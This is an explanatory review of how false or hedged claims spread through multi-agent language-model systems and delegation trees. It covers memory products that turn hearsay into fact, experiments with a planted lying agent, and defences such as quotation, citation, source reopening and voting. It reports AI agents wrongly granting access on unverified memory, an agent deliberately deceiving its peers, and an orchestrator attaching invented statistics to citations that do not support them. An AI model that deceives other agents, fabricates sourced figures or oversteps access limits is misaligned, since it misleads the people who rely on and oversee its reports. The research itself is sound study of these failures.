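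The studies' results therefore conflict on whether models favour negative content. They used different models, and newer ones may write more calmly than the ChatGPT of January 2023. They also used different measures. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events and warnings survived, while the others mostly scored the tone of the language. These measures can give different results because a model can keep all the bad news in a story and still report it calmly.

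Information about danger seems to survive retelling better than other negative content. Threats outlasted ordinary complaints in the shoe report, anxiety outlasted disgust in the posts, and Xia and colleagues found that summaries reduced fear less often than anger. People who passed along information about triclosan in chains also kept alarming statements longer than reassuring ones. The story of the 44-year-old man might therefore lose its drama as it passes through a tree of models but keep its false conclusion, and the calmer tone would make that conclusion harder to tell from a sound finding.

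The last hop can reverse this pattern. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model rewrite the final messages for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that were still mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the rest became hopeful. If the hospital's drug were dangerous, a warning could pass through every layer of the tree, and the final rewrite could still turn it into encouraging news for the chair.

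## Hearsay and false reports in AI agent systems

The models in the telephone games only rewrote texts. In a working agent system, an agent also acts on what it reads, for example by approving a payment or giving someone access to a file, so researchers can see whether it relied on a report. Many of these systems store text between tasks, so a false statement can reach an agent that starts work months later.

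An agent that has nothing to compare a false report with may accept it and pass it on. This uncritical relay can carry a falsehood to the root, but unlike selection, it doesn't increase the share of false reports at each layer.

### A remark that went out of date

Long-term memory for agents often works by extraction, in which software picks out what look like lasting facts from a conversation, rewrites them as short statements and stores them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that do this, mem0 and LangMem.

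In the test conversations, someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. Alice later drops from admin to viewer, the lowest of four access levels. An agent that controls access reads the stored memory and decides whether to grant Alice's requests, deny them or escalate them to someone else for a decision.

If the conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the old remark as a fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. Mem0 recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". LangMem recorded that the promotion happened "last week", and that wording would remain in the record a year later.

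Nobody in this test lied, and the remark was true when it was made. The same thing could happen at the hospital if a memory product stored the doctor's account of the 44-year-old man and his hepatitis result arrived a month later. Every agent that consulted the memory would still read that the drug had caused a healthy man's liver to fail.

The sample remarks for mem0 and LangMem are casual rather than hedged, although Kwon describes the products as turning hedged remarks into confident facts. One remark begins "Oh by the way", and none contains a word like "probably", so these products mainly removed the signs that someone had mentioned the promotion in passing. Kwon tried real hedges on a third product, Zep, which stores facts as a network and revises them when new information arrives. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 trials, but it did so with "rumor has it"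 in 11 of 12. When a claim came with its source's name, Zep dropped the attribution all 12 times.

### The wording that agents obeyed

To find out what the access agent was responding to, Kwon skipped the memory products and put different wordings of the same false claim directly into the agent's instructions. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba served as the agent.

| How the agent learned that Alice was an admin | Wrongly granted requests, lowest to highest model |
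|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% |
| "A user states" that she is | 47–81% |
| The "system of record" as the stated source | 81% |
| She is "reportedly" an admin | 68–81% |
| She is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0–40% |
| Recorded as an admin but never verified | 0–1% |

The figure is 81% because of the mix of requests, not because the agents hesitated. After a flat statement, they granted everything an admin may have and refused only what is reserved for an owner. A general tendency to approve requests doesn't explain this, because when Alice really was an admin and the memory flatly stated that she was a viewer, all three models in that test denied her legitimate requests every time.

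The stated source of a claim made almost no difference. An anonymous claim worked as well as one attributed to an official register, and only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was noticeably more careful when the claim was attributed to "a user". The result was similar when the agents approved expenses instead of access. A parent agent that behaves like this would give the doctor's account and the registry of 40,000 patients equal weight if both arrived as flat statements.

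Most of the models treated claims marked "reportedly" as if they were stated outright, though a human reader would take the word as a hedge. In the explanations they wrote with their decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes repeated the word when they granted a request, but never treated it as a sign of doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway. The strongest model in a follow-up test, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across several hearsay wordings, so this weakness may lessen as models improve.

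Each agent had only one claim about Alice's access to go on, so none of this is selection. In the sweetener chains, texts drifted towards a standard level of confidence, whereas a memory product can turn a rumour into an unhedged statement in one step. If an agent had to choose between that statement and other reports that kept their hedges, it might choose the rumour.

### Doubt that nobody wrote down

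Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that agents usually hand over a decision with no sign of how close it was. If an agent narrowly prefers one search query to another, the next agent receives the same query it would have received if the choice had been obvious, with no hedge to pass on. They call this confidence laundering. An uncertain decision becomes a tidy query, table entry or tool command, and later agents trust it too much because it looks finished.

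In the hospital example, a junior reader might think it 55% likely that the drug caused the man's liver failure. If her form has only "yes" and "no" boxes, her section reader can't tell her answer from that of a colleague who is certain. The caveat is missing because the form had no room for it, not because a later reader dropped it.

Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested was less overconfident about an earlier model's output when it also received a signal of that model's uncertainty. They then compared signals, using one small model and one set of questions. A signal from the earlier model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, worked best, ahead of a confidence score and a written description of the doubt. However, using activations requires access to the model's internals, and the models in a tree have to be compatible. A written hedge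 is less informative but can be passed to any model.

### Labels, orders and a second source

In another of Kwon's tests, attaching a warning to doubtful memories helped much more with some models than with others. The access agent wrongly granted 77% of requests when the stored claim had no warning. When the claim was labeled as unverified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 18%, Haiku 33% and Llama 71%. The label had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B.

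This is odd, because the same two models had granted nothing when the claim itself read "recorded but never verified". Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a label beside a confident statement more easily than doubt within the statement itself. Instructing the extraction software to keep people's hedges cut wrong grants on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and the agent still decided correctly when the original statement was confident and true.

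When ordered to distrust the memory and escalate, none of the models wrongly granted access. But when Kwon gave the agents a correct memory with the same order, they escalated every request. They had stopped deciding rather than learned to tell good memories from bad ones. Similarly, a section reader who sends every report back as doubtful will never mislead the chair, but will leave the chair without any information.

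Adding a second source restored correct decisions. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, alongside the memory that listed her as an admin, all three decided every request correctly and escalated none. They followed the directory even without the order to distrust the memory. However, the directory was always right, and its authority was clear to the agents. The experiment didn't test two sources of unknown quality, which is what a parent in a delegation tree usually has.

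Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested a situation closer to that position. A parent agent reached a conclusion, such as which category of spending was largest, and later corrected it. Its subagent received the underlying figures, so it could work out the right answer itself. When the subagent received only these figures and the outdated conclusion, it gave the outdated answer 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the model.

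The results changed when the subagent received the corrected conclusion as well. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters then gave the outdated answer only 2% to 3% of the time, even when the message repeated the outdated conclusion 32 times and the corrected one only once. The two smaller models still gave it about half the time. It helped that the figures supported the corrected conclusion, so the models could check which conclusion fitted them. All four models are small by current standards, and the trend suggests that stronger parent agents would choose well when they have both a competing report and some evidence.

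### A false claim with nothing against it

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how far a claim can spread among many agents when no such rival exists. They invented 540 false claims, each stating that some named thing belongs to a group, and set up networks of six agents. One agent in each network was told to promote a claim, and it began by publishing an article on a simulated web. The other five were free to judge for themselves. In each of ten rounds, they searched the web, read messages from their neighbours, consulted their own notes and stated whether they accepted the claim. Those that accepted it also published an article supporting it.

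When Yu and colleagues asked the models about the false claims outside the network, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds in the network, the honest agents accepted far more, averaging 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, the highest of the ten models. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Within the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 94.5% for the one with 32 billion.

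The claims also persisted without their promoter. In tests with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the promoting agent after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. Yu and colleagues also cite a similar case outside the laboratory, a 2026 investigation in China in which paid services posted many articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it.

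The agents' acceptance of these claims is understandable, because the simulated web contained no page that mentioned the invented things before the experiment began. An agent that searched for the claim therefore found articles supporting it and none against it, much as it would for a true claim about something obscure. When Yu and colleagues added articles that refuted the claim, acceptance in one of the small models fell from 84% to 57%. A correction sent to every agent lowered it to 28%, while general advice to think independently lowered it only to 80%. As with the staff directory, specific contrary evidence helped much more than a general call for caution.

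This is relay, since the agents never had to choose between a true claim and a false one. But persuasiveness did affect how far a falsehood spread, which is relevant to selection. Across four Qwen models, agents accepted 98% of the most plausible claims and 82% of the impossible ones. To estimate the persuasive advantage *w*, Yu and colleagues would have needed a matching set of true claims about equally unfamiliar things. If agents accepted those at the same rate, *w* would be 1, and the false claims would have no advantage even though they spread to nearly every agent.

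### A liar with an honest witness beside her

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, put true and false reports side by side. In one of their 120 stories, a turnip moves from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and finally back to the pantry. Five agents each see only some of the moves and have to work out together where the turnip ended up. Two of them, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. In the honest version, both report it. In the deceptive version, Lucas still reports it, but Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

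The agents exchanged testimony, then discussed it for three rounds. Yan and colleagues ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and counted the final votes of the four agents not in Hannah's position. A majority of the four named the right location in 72.5% of the honest runs but only 14.2% of the deceptive ones. In about half of the deceptive runs that failed, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents reached no conclusion. Most of the damage occurred during the first exchange of testimony, before any discussion.

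In the deceptive runs, the three agents who hadn't seen the last move adopted the false testimony in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4%. The ratio of the two, a *w* of about 2.8, overstates selection for falsehood, because agents preferred the testimony from Hannah's position even when it was true. In the honest runs, they adopted it in about 61% of statements, far more often than the other witness's. Comparing false and true testimony from that position gives a ratio of 70.7 to 61.4, or a *w* of about 1.15. With three reports per parent, a *w* of that size would raise the share of falsehoods from 1% to only about 2.4% over ten layers.

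Even the small remaining advantage may come from how the lies were constructed. Hannah's story includes the move Lucas saw and adds a later one, so his testimony can't refute hers. Invented moves like this one did more harm than the experiment's two other kinds of lie, which misstated the timing of something. An honest but mistaken report could have the same advantage if it seems more recent or more complete than its rivals.

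Yan and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to test what happens when the liar leaves. The remaining four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the agent in Hannah's position submitted an empty message and left, but in only 37 when it submitted the false testimony and left. In the last round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony, and 197 of them adopted its conclusion. This version more closely matches a delegation tree, where a leaf sends up its report and takes no further part.

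The false testimony spread more when the liar stayed. By the second round, almost no agents had cited only the true evidence if the liar was still present, but many had if it had left. So the false claim spread partly because the liar kept repeating it, which is neither selection nor relay by honest agents. Whether the liar stayed made fairly little difference to the final votes.

### Sincere mistakes in a debate

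Leaf agents in an honest delegation tree don't make up reports on purpose, but they can be wrong in good faith. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three copies of a model debated questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. One, two or all three had first read a passage that supported a wrong answer, but none had instructions to deceive. Reading such a passage lowered the accuracy of a single agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question.

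The debates seemed to withstand one misinformed agent quite well, possibly just because the other two outvoted it. To check this, Becker and colleagues had three copies answer separately, with the same number misinformed, and took the majority answer. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than answering separately, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points when the debaters voted at the end. Discussion apparently can help a wrong minority when one agent is misinformed, but it can also help the right answer when most or all of them are.

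Becker and colleagues also looked at why agents changed their minds, which makes their study the most useful of these for the question of selection. A misinformed agent disagreed with any given colleague in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for two agents that had not read the passage. But after the first turn, agents that faced a disagreement switched to the misinformed agent's answer less often than to that of a dissenting colleague who had not read the passage. This held in all nine combinations of model and task, although the difference could have been chance in two of them. After the second turn, there was no difference.

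The dissenting colleague was usually right, so this comes close to comparing a false answer with a true one, and it implies a *w* below 1. The false answers still spread because their holders disagreed with everyone, which gave the others many more occasions to switch. The equivalent in a delegation tree is a false claim that appears in many leaf reports, perhaps because the leaves read the same page, rather than one that is chosen over a sound report when the two are compared on equal terms.

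Correct information also spread better than false information in some of the debates. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a passage that supported the right answer produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three agents, while misinforming one agent did 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller for general-knowledge questions, and one of the three models showed none.

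Agents adopted the misinformed answer in 24% to 62% of cases when its holder spoke last, but in 0% to 17% when its holder spoke first. A section reader who reads three reports in sequence might likewise give the last one too much weight. If the order were random, this would favour true and false reports equally.

Here, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents were misinformed and voted, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. Kwon's label was much less dependable, probably because the access agents had no other information about Alice, whereas an agent that doubts a passage about common sense can fall back on what it already knows.

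The same difference may explain why the liar did so much more damage than the misinformed debaters. Of the agents who heard Hannah, only Lucas had seen the last move. The others had no knowledge of their own to check her story against. This fits what Jones and colleagues found with people. The chair of the hospital committee is in the same position as the agents who heard Hannah.

### Two measures of error amplification

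How the agents are connected may also affect how many errors reach the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while agents under a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

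In the independent arrangement, agents work on the task without seeing one another's results, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the central arrangement, a coordinator divides up the work, checks the results and writes the answer. Both are delegation trees with one layer below the root, but only in the central arrangement does the root check the results.

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 figure as the extra computation that results from coordination failures between agents. It is a trace-level measure, estimated from the record of the agents' work and not from their final answers. It cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents failed on about 53% of tasks and 17 times that would exceed 100%. The 95% confidence intervals are 14.3 to 20.1 for independent agents and 3.8 to 5.0 for central coordination, so the difference is clear.

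It is less clear what the difference means. In a separate count of error types, Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among independent agents, since these don't coordinate. Yet independent agents scored by far the highest on a measure of the work such failures cause. The score also had no significant effect of its own on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the systems.

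The task-level measure is simpler. It is the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent:

amplification = (1 − *P*ₘ) / (1 − *P*ₛ),

where *P*ₘ and *P*ₛ are the shares of tasks that the multi-agent system and the single agent complete successfully. A value above 1 means that the extra agents made things worse. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates are 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for central coordination. These give 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents, and 0.537/0.534, or 1.01, for central coordination. On average, then, independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and centrally coordinated ones failed about equally often.

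*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a similar amplification factor for false statements, 1.34, in networks of six agents that exchanged answers for five rounds. The factor fell to 1.08 when the system checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and cut off the worst of them.

The averages in Kim and colleagues' study obscure large differences between tasks. Central coordination raised the success rate by 81% on financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions. It halved the success rate on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, and independent agents did worse still. Much of the loss in the game came from dividing work that one agent could have done in three steps, so the game results are weak evidence about whether false reports spread.

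The coordinator caught some errors. Single agents left out necessary information in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, independent agents in 24% and centrally coordinated ones in 8%. Contradictions also became less common. This is mild evidence against a general preference for false reports, because a coordinator with that preference should have made its agents' errors more common. But the researchers did not track whether the coordinator passed on false reports more readily than true ones, so *w* can't be estimated from the study. The study also had only one layer of agents below the coordinator, so it can't show whether a small preference would compound across layers.

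## Defences that tie each claim to its source

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first deep delegation trees of language models, which used versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Errors built up in the tree because no model above the leaves was given the book's text. Those models are long out of date, but this cause of error still applies.

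### Judging a summary without reading the book

Software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three hops.

People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, so they judged each summary only against the text that the model had just condensed. Above the leaves of the tree, that text consisted of other summaries. Reading and summarising a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

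For the final test in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the model's summaries. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, which the paper describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Most were much worse. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate steps, because they contained errors from every layer.

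One error came from a short passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf was given only the passage and reported that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone checking the next summary up against its input would have marked "in marriage" as accurate. A proposal also matters more to a plot than a dance, so a parent short of space would probably keep the false event, where it might have dropped the true one.

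Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let people consult the book whenever the summaries were contradictory or confusing. They didn't try this, partly because their models could take in so little text. Such checks might still have missed the proposal, because it is neither contradictory nor confusing.

### Why longer context windows haven't solved it

Newer models can read an entire book at once, but their summaries still contain errors. For *FABLES* (2024), people checked 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 recent books they had already read. The summaries often left out key events and gave too much weight to the ending. Models acting as checkers couldn't reliably spot the unfaithful claims, even when given the full book. These models were from early 2024, and current ones may be better checkers.

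A good summary doesn't prove that a model relied on the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries written from the full text were usually better, but for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the ones written from memory were often better.

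Summaries of summaries are still common when a text is too long or the work has to be split. *ConCise* (2026) explains that, mathematically, a summary written only from an earlier summary can't contain more information about the source than the earlier one did. Each rewrite can therefore lose details, and *MaxIM* (2026) adds that the model can't recover them unless it sees the source again. *ConCise* avoids repeated rewriting by adding each new conclusion to a list and leaving earlier entries unchanged.

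Several defences give a parent more than the latest retelling of a claim. The weakest passes along a short quotation from the source, and the strongest has the parent open the source itself.

### Verbatim quotation

An exact quotation can't drift from its source, and a program can check it at any layer by searching the source for the same words, as some debate experiments do. Even a close paraphrase gave some protection in the human telephone games.

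*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared quotations with retellings inside AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia. One agent searches the web and copies each snippet word for word from a single page. A second writes notes based on the search results, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Only 3.8% of the snippets were misleading because they lacked context, while 70.8% of the sentences in the notes contained a mistake. Most of those mistakes were statements that the second agent's input didn't support.

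The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a small model wrote the notes and a note could fail in more ways than a snippet. But when the researchers gave the orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes, the reports improved. The share of claims supported by a citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The overall quality score stayed about the same. Some of the first gain may be luck, because the test used only 50 questions and the 64.5% and 69.7% figures each have a standard error of about four points.

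Quotations work less well on their own. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, summarised long books and court documents in layers, much as OpenAI had. They checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand:

| What each parent received | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% |
| Summaries and extracts from the book | 72.7% |
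| Extracts only | 48.8% |

Parents that saw only extracts tended to give too much space to casual dialogue and scene descriptions and to miss important events. The hand check probably covered only a few dozen claims per summary, but automatic comparisons with expert-written summaries of 345 documents supported its findings. Automatic comparisons with the source text, however, favoured the extracts-only method. A developer who measured only whether summaries matched the source could have chosen the method that conveyed the story worst.

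### Citations carried upward

A citation is shorter than a quotation and leads to the whole document, including whatever a quotation would leave out. But it helps only if every agent that relays the claim keeps the citation and the document supports the claim.

In current systems, that often fails. Hirsch and colleagues traced claims in the final reports of AI-Q and two other open-source research systems, using 20 questions:

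| System | Claims without a supporting citation | Share of these errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 41.3% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 71.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.9% | 95% |

A claim without a supporting citation may still be true. MS-Agent's citations were much worse than AI-Q's, but multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly 8% of MS-Agent's claims were hallucinations, compared with roughly 13% of AI-Q's. These are estimates by a model, whose verdicts on individual sentences matched people's in 76% of cases.

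TrajectoryKit runs on a small model, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on overall quality. A parent that judged reports by how good they seemed would have had little reason to reject TrajectoryKit's, and the precise figures and citations might have made them more persuasive.

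Most of AI-Q's errors arose at the last hop, where the orchestrator wrote the report, but others began lower in the tree. In one pattern, the search agent invented a claim and both agents above it passed it on faithfully. In another, agents passed a statistic up word for word with a citation that had never supported it. Adding a single instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised the share of supported claims about as much as the snippets did.

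Commercial systems seem to do better, though their scores depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but that the facts on those pages often didn't match the claims. When models searched more, factual accuracy fell while the links stayed as good as before. A parent agent that only checks whether a link works and is on topic would miss most of these mismatches.

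A citation that nobody opens functions as an endorsement. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an endorsement requires trust in everyone who relays it, whereas anyone at any layer can examine a reason they can retrieve. Lumbroso cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

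### Passing documents by reference

A child can also store a document and tell its parent where to find it, so that no agent has to retell it. Anthropic recommends this for outputs such as code, reports and data visualisations. Subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent short references, which prevents loss as the work passes through several stages and avoids the need to copy it.

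Anthropic gives no figures for how much this helps. It protects a file's contents only from distortion in later retellings, so a false claim already in a subagent's report reaches the lead agent unchanged. Once the research is finished, a separate agent in Anthropic's system adds citations by finding the passages in the documents that support the report. Such an agent might find a plausible source for a claim that came from somewhere else.

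The best evidence for passing by reference comes from a chain of 65 delegations. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 1,284 tasks that simulate a student's academic year. The full record was far too long for the model's context window, so whenever the window filled, the agent handed the remaining tasks to a fresh subagent with a reference to the complete history, which the subagent could search with code.

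One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. In one typical run, the agent had delegated 65 times by then. The latest subagent searched the history for the terms in the question, found the lecture and answered correctly. If each delegation had deleted a random 5% of the history, less than 4% of it would have remained.

In a comparison system, the agents could also delegate but had to copy out any text they passed on. They were instructed to copy the user's prompt word for word, but after several delegations, important parts were missing or badly garbled. These parts included the instructions to keep a history and to search for lecture content in exams, and in most runs the agents eventually stopped keeping a history as a result. On tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, the comparison system succeeded 38.5% of the time, while the system with references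 succeeded 72.5% of the time at only slightly higher cost.

The result shows that references can prevent loss and drift over many hops, but a chain like this doesn't test selection. The history was also a reliable record of what had happened.

### Letting the parent reopen the source

A parent that opens the original document reads the source directly, however deep the tree is, just as the people who wrote the control summaries in the telephone-game experiment worked directly from the medical abstracts. But if the root opened every document, there would be no reason to delegate, so it needs a way to choose which ones to open.

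*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a memory system that stores an agent's past conversations in full and keeps short summaries that link to the original pages. For each question, a small model called the router decides whether the summaries are enough or whether to open the pages. Suppose a user once mentioned a severe peanut allergy, but the summary lists only "dietary preferences". If the user asks whether a snack is safe, the router should detect that the summary isn't enough and open the original page.

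On a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the system's accuracy was 0.755 with summaries alone and 0.873 when it always used the full record. With the router, the system used the full record for 39% of the questions and its accuracy was 0.851, about four fifths of the possible gain. It processed 54% fewer tokens than with the full record every time, or 46% fewer including the router's own input.

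The links from summaries to pages also helped. On questions where the router went back to the record, accuracy was 81.7% with the links and 77.5% when the system had to search everything.

The router caught 71.7% of the questions that the summaries got wrong and the full record got right. If every parent caught that share of persuasive falsehoods, the falsehoods would die out in the worked model unless *w* was above about 3.5, even with very many reports per parent. But Zhu and colleagues trained the router to notice when a summary lacks the details a question needs, which is a different skill from spotting falsehoods. The story of the 44-year-old man has a patient, a date and a cause, so it looks complete. A router might send the chair back to the vague registry summary and let the false story through.

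Agents may also fail to open a source when they should. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a test of legal agents, giving the agents a stored summary of each document did not help overall. They did worst on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, because they treated the summaries as shorter versions of the documents instead of using them to find the right passage. Procedures that made the agents retrieve and verify evidence worked better.

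Software can at least preserve the link between a claim and its source. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a system in which software, not the model, attaches the identifiers of the original messages to every summary, so no rewording can remove them. Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that they can't guarantee the agent will use these identifiers.

### What provenance cannot do

Provenance shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. The doctor did write that the drug caused the man's liver to fail. Even if a section reader quoted the account exactly, cited it correctly and attached the whole document, the chair would still be reading a false claim. She would notice that the account mentions no hepatitis test only if she thought to look for one.

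Provenance would still help her weigh the evidence. She could see that one report describes a single patient and the other describes 40,000, and she could check whether reports that agree share a source. But a source that contradicts the claim may help more, as the staff directory did for the agents that controlled access.

Accurate quotations can also mislead by omission. A reader could quote the trial report as saying that liver enzymes "rose in 14 of 600 patients" and leave out the placebo group and the patients' recovery. A program that only checked whether the quoted words appear in the report would accept the quotation.

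Some citations lead only to another agent's account of the source. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited an agent's internal notes instead of a source document. A chair who followed such a citation would get one layer closer to the evidence without reaching it. A claim can also be false even when its citation points to the right passage. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes one case in which a model marked which block of a document its evidence came from, but credited some judges with an opinion that appears nowhere in the document.

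Other claims have no single source. No document the committee could consult establishes whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the hospital's own patients. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds up through many details, each too small for a chapter summary. The theme may be real even though no passage states it. A rule that rejects every claim without a citation would also reject conclusions like these, yet it would accept a false claim with a convincing citation. In the worked model, a check that rejects enough sound reports can make falsehoods more common.

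### How many claims to trace

A root that can't open every source can check a random sample. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a long report are unsupported. The chance that a randomly chosen claim is supported is 0.95, so the chance that *n* such claims are all supported is 0.95^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, an auditor needs

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

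She therefore has to trace 59 claims, and must follow each to the original document instead of stopping at the report one layer down. The number depends strongly on how common unsupported claims are:

| Unsupported claims | Claims to trace for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 41.3% (AI-Q's rate) | 6 |

These figures assume a very long report. If the report has 200 claims, ten of them unsupported, she needs to trace only 51, because each supported claim she traces slightly raises the share of unsupported claims among the rest. The figures also assume that she recognises every unsupported claim she traces. If she misses a quarter of them, she needs to trace 79 claims in a very long report instead of 59.

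If all 59 randomly sampled claims are supported, the report may still contain unsupported ones, but they probably make up less than 5% of its claims. This result helps in deciding how far to trust a system in general, but is much less useful for finding one persuasive falsehood. If only one claim out of 200 is false, a random sample of 59 has a 29.5% chance of including it.

The chair should therefore start by tracing the claims that her decision depends on, then check a random sample of the rest. If she is about to reject the drug because of a claim that it destroyed a healthy man's liver, she should trace that claim first. She will find that the doctor's account supports it, so she then has to phone the doctor to check the account itself.

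## Defences that recheck and challenge answers between layers

The doctor's account of the man of 44 shows that a claim can match its source exactly and still be false. Before passing an answer up, a parent can have others answer the same question, let an opponent attack the answer, or test it in practice.

### Asking again and taking a vote

Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

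3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If all three readers always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single reader. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that voting among perfectly correlated models gains nothing, even with an unlimited number of them. If the readers share one judgement on half of the questions and judge the other half independently, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

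Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER prompted fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with the current position to get the next move and the resulting position. It kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

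If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability

*p^k* / [*p^k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*].

A model that errs once in 1,000 moves has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 moves without a mistake. With a margin of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without error is 99.9%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

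The puzzle suited this method in several ways, none of which applies to the hospital's section readers. Every move had a right answer that a program could check, although MAKER used no such program while it worked. The instructions included the winning strategy, so each copy only had to apply it to the current position. Votes were easy to count because any two correct answers were identical. The researchers could also measure in advance how often the model repeated its errors, and in two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. Each copy also passed on the complete position of the disks, so no information was lost between steps.

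Voting favours the answer that voters are most likely to choose, whether or not it is correct. If 60% of readers believe a persuasive falsehood and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the falsehood has a 77% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of ten votes raises that chance to 98%.

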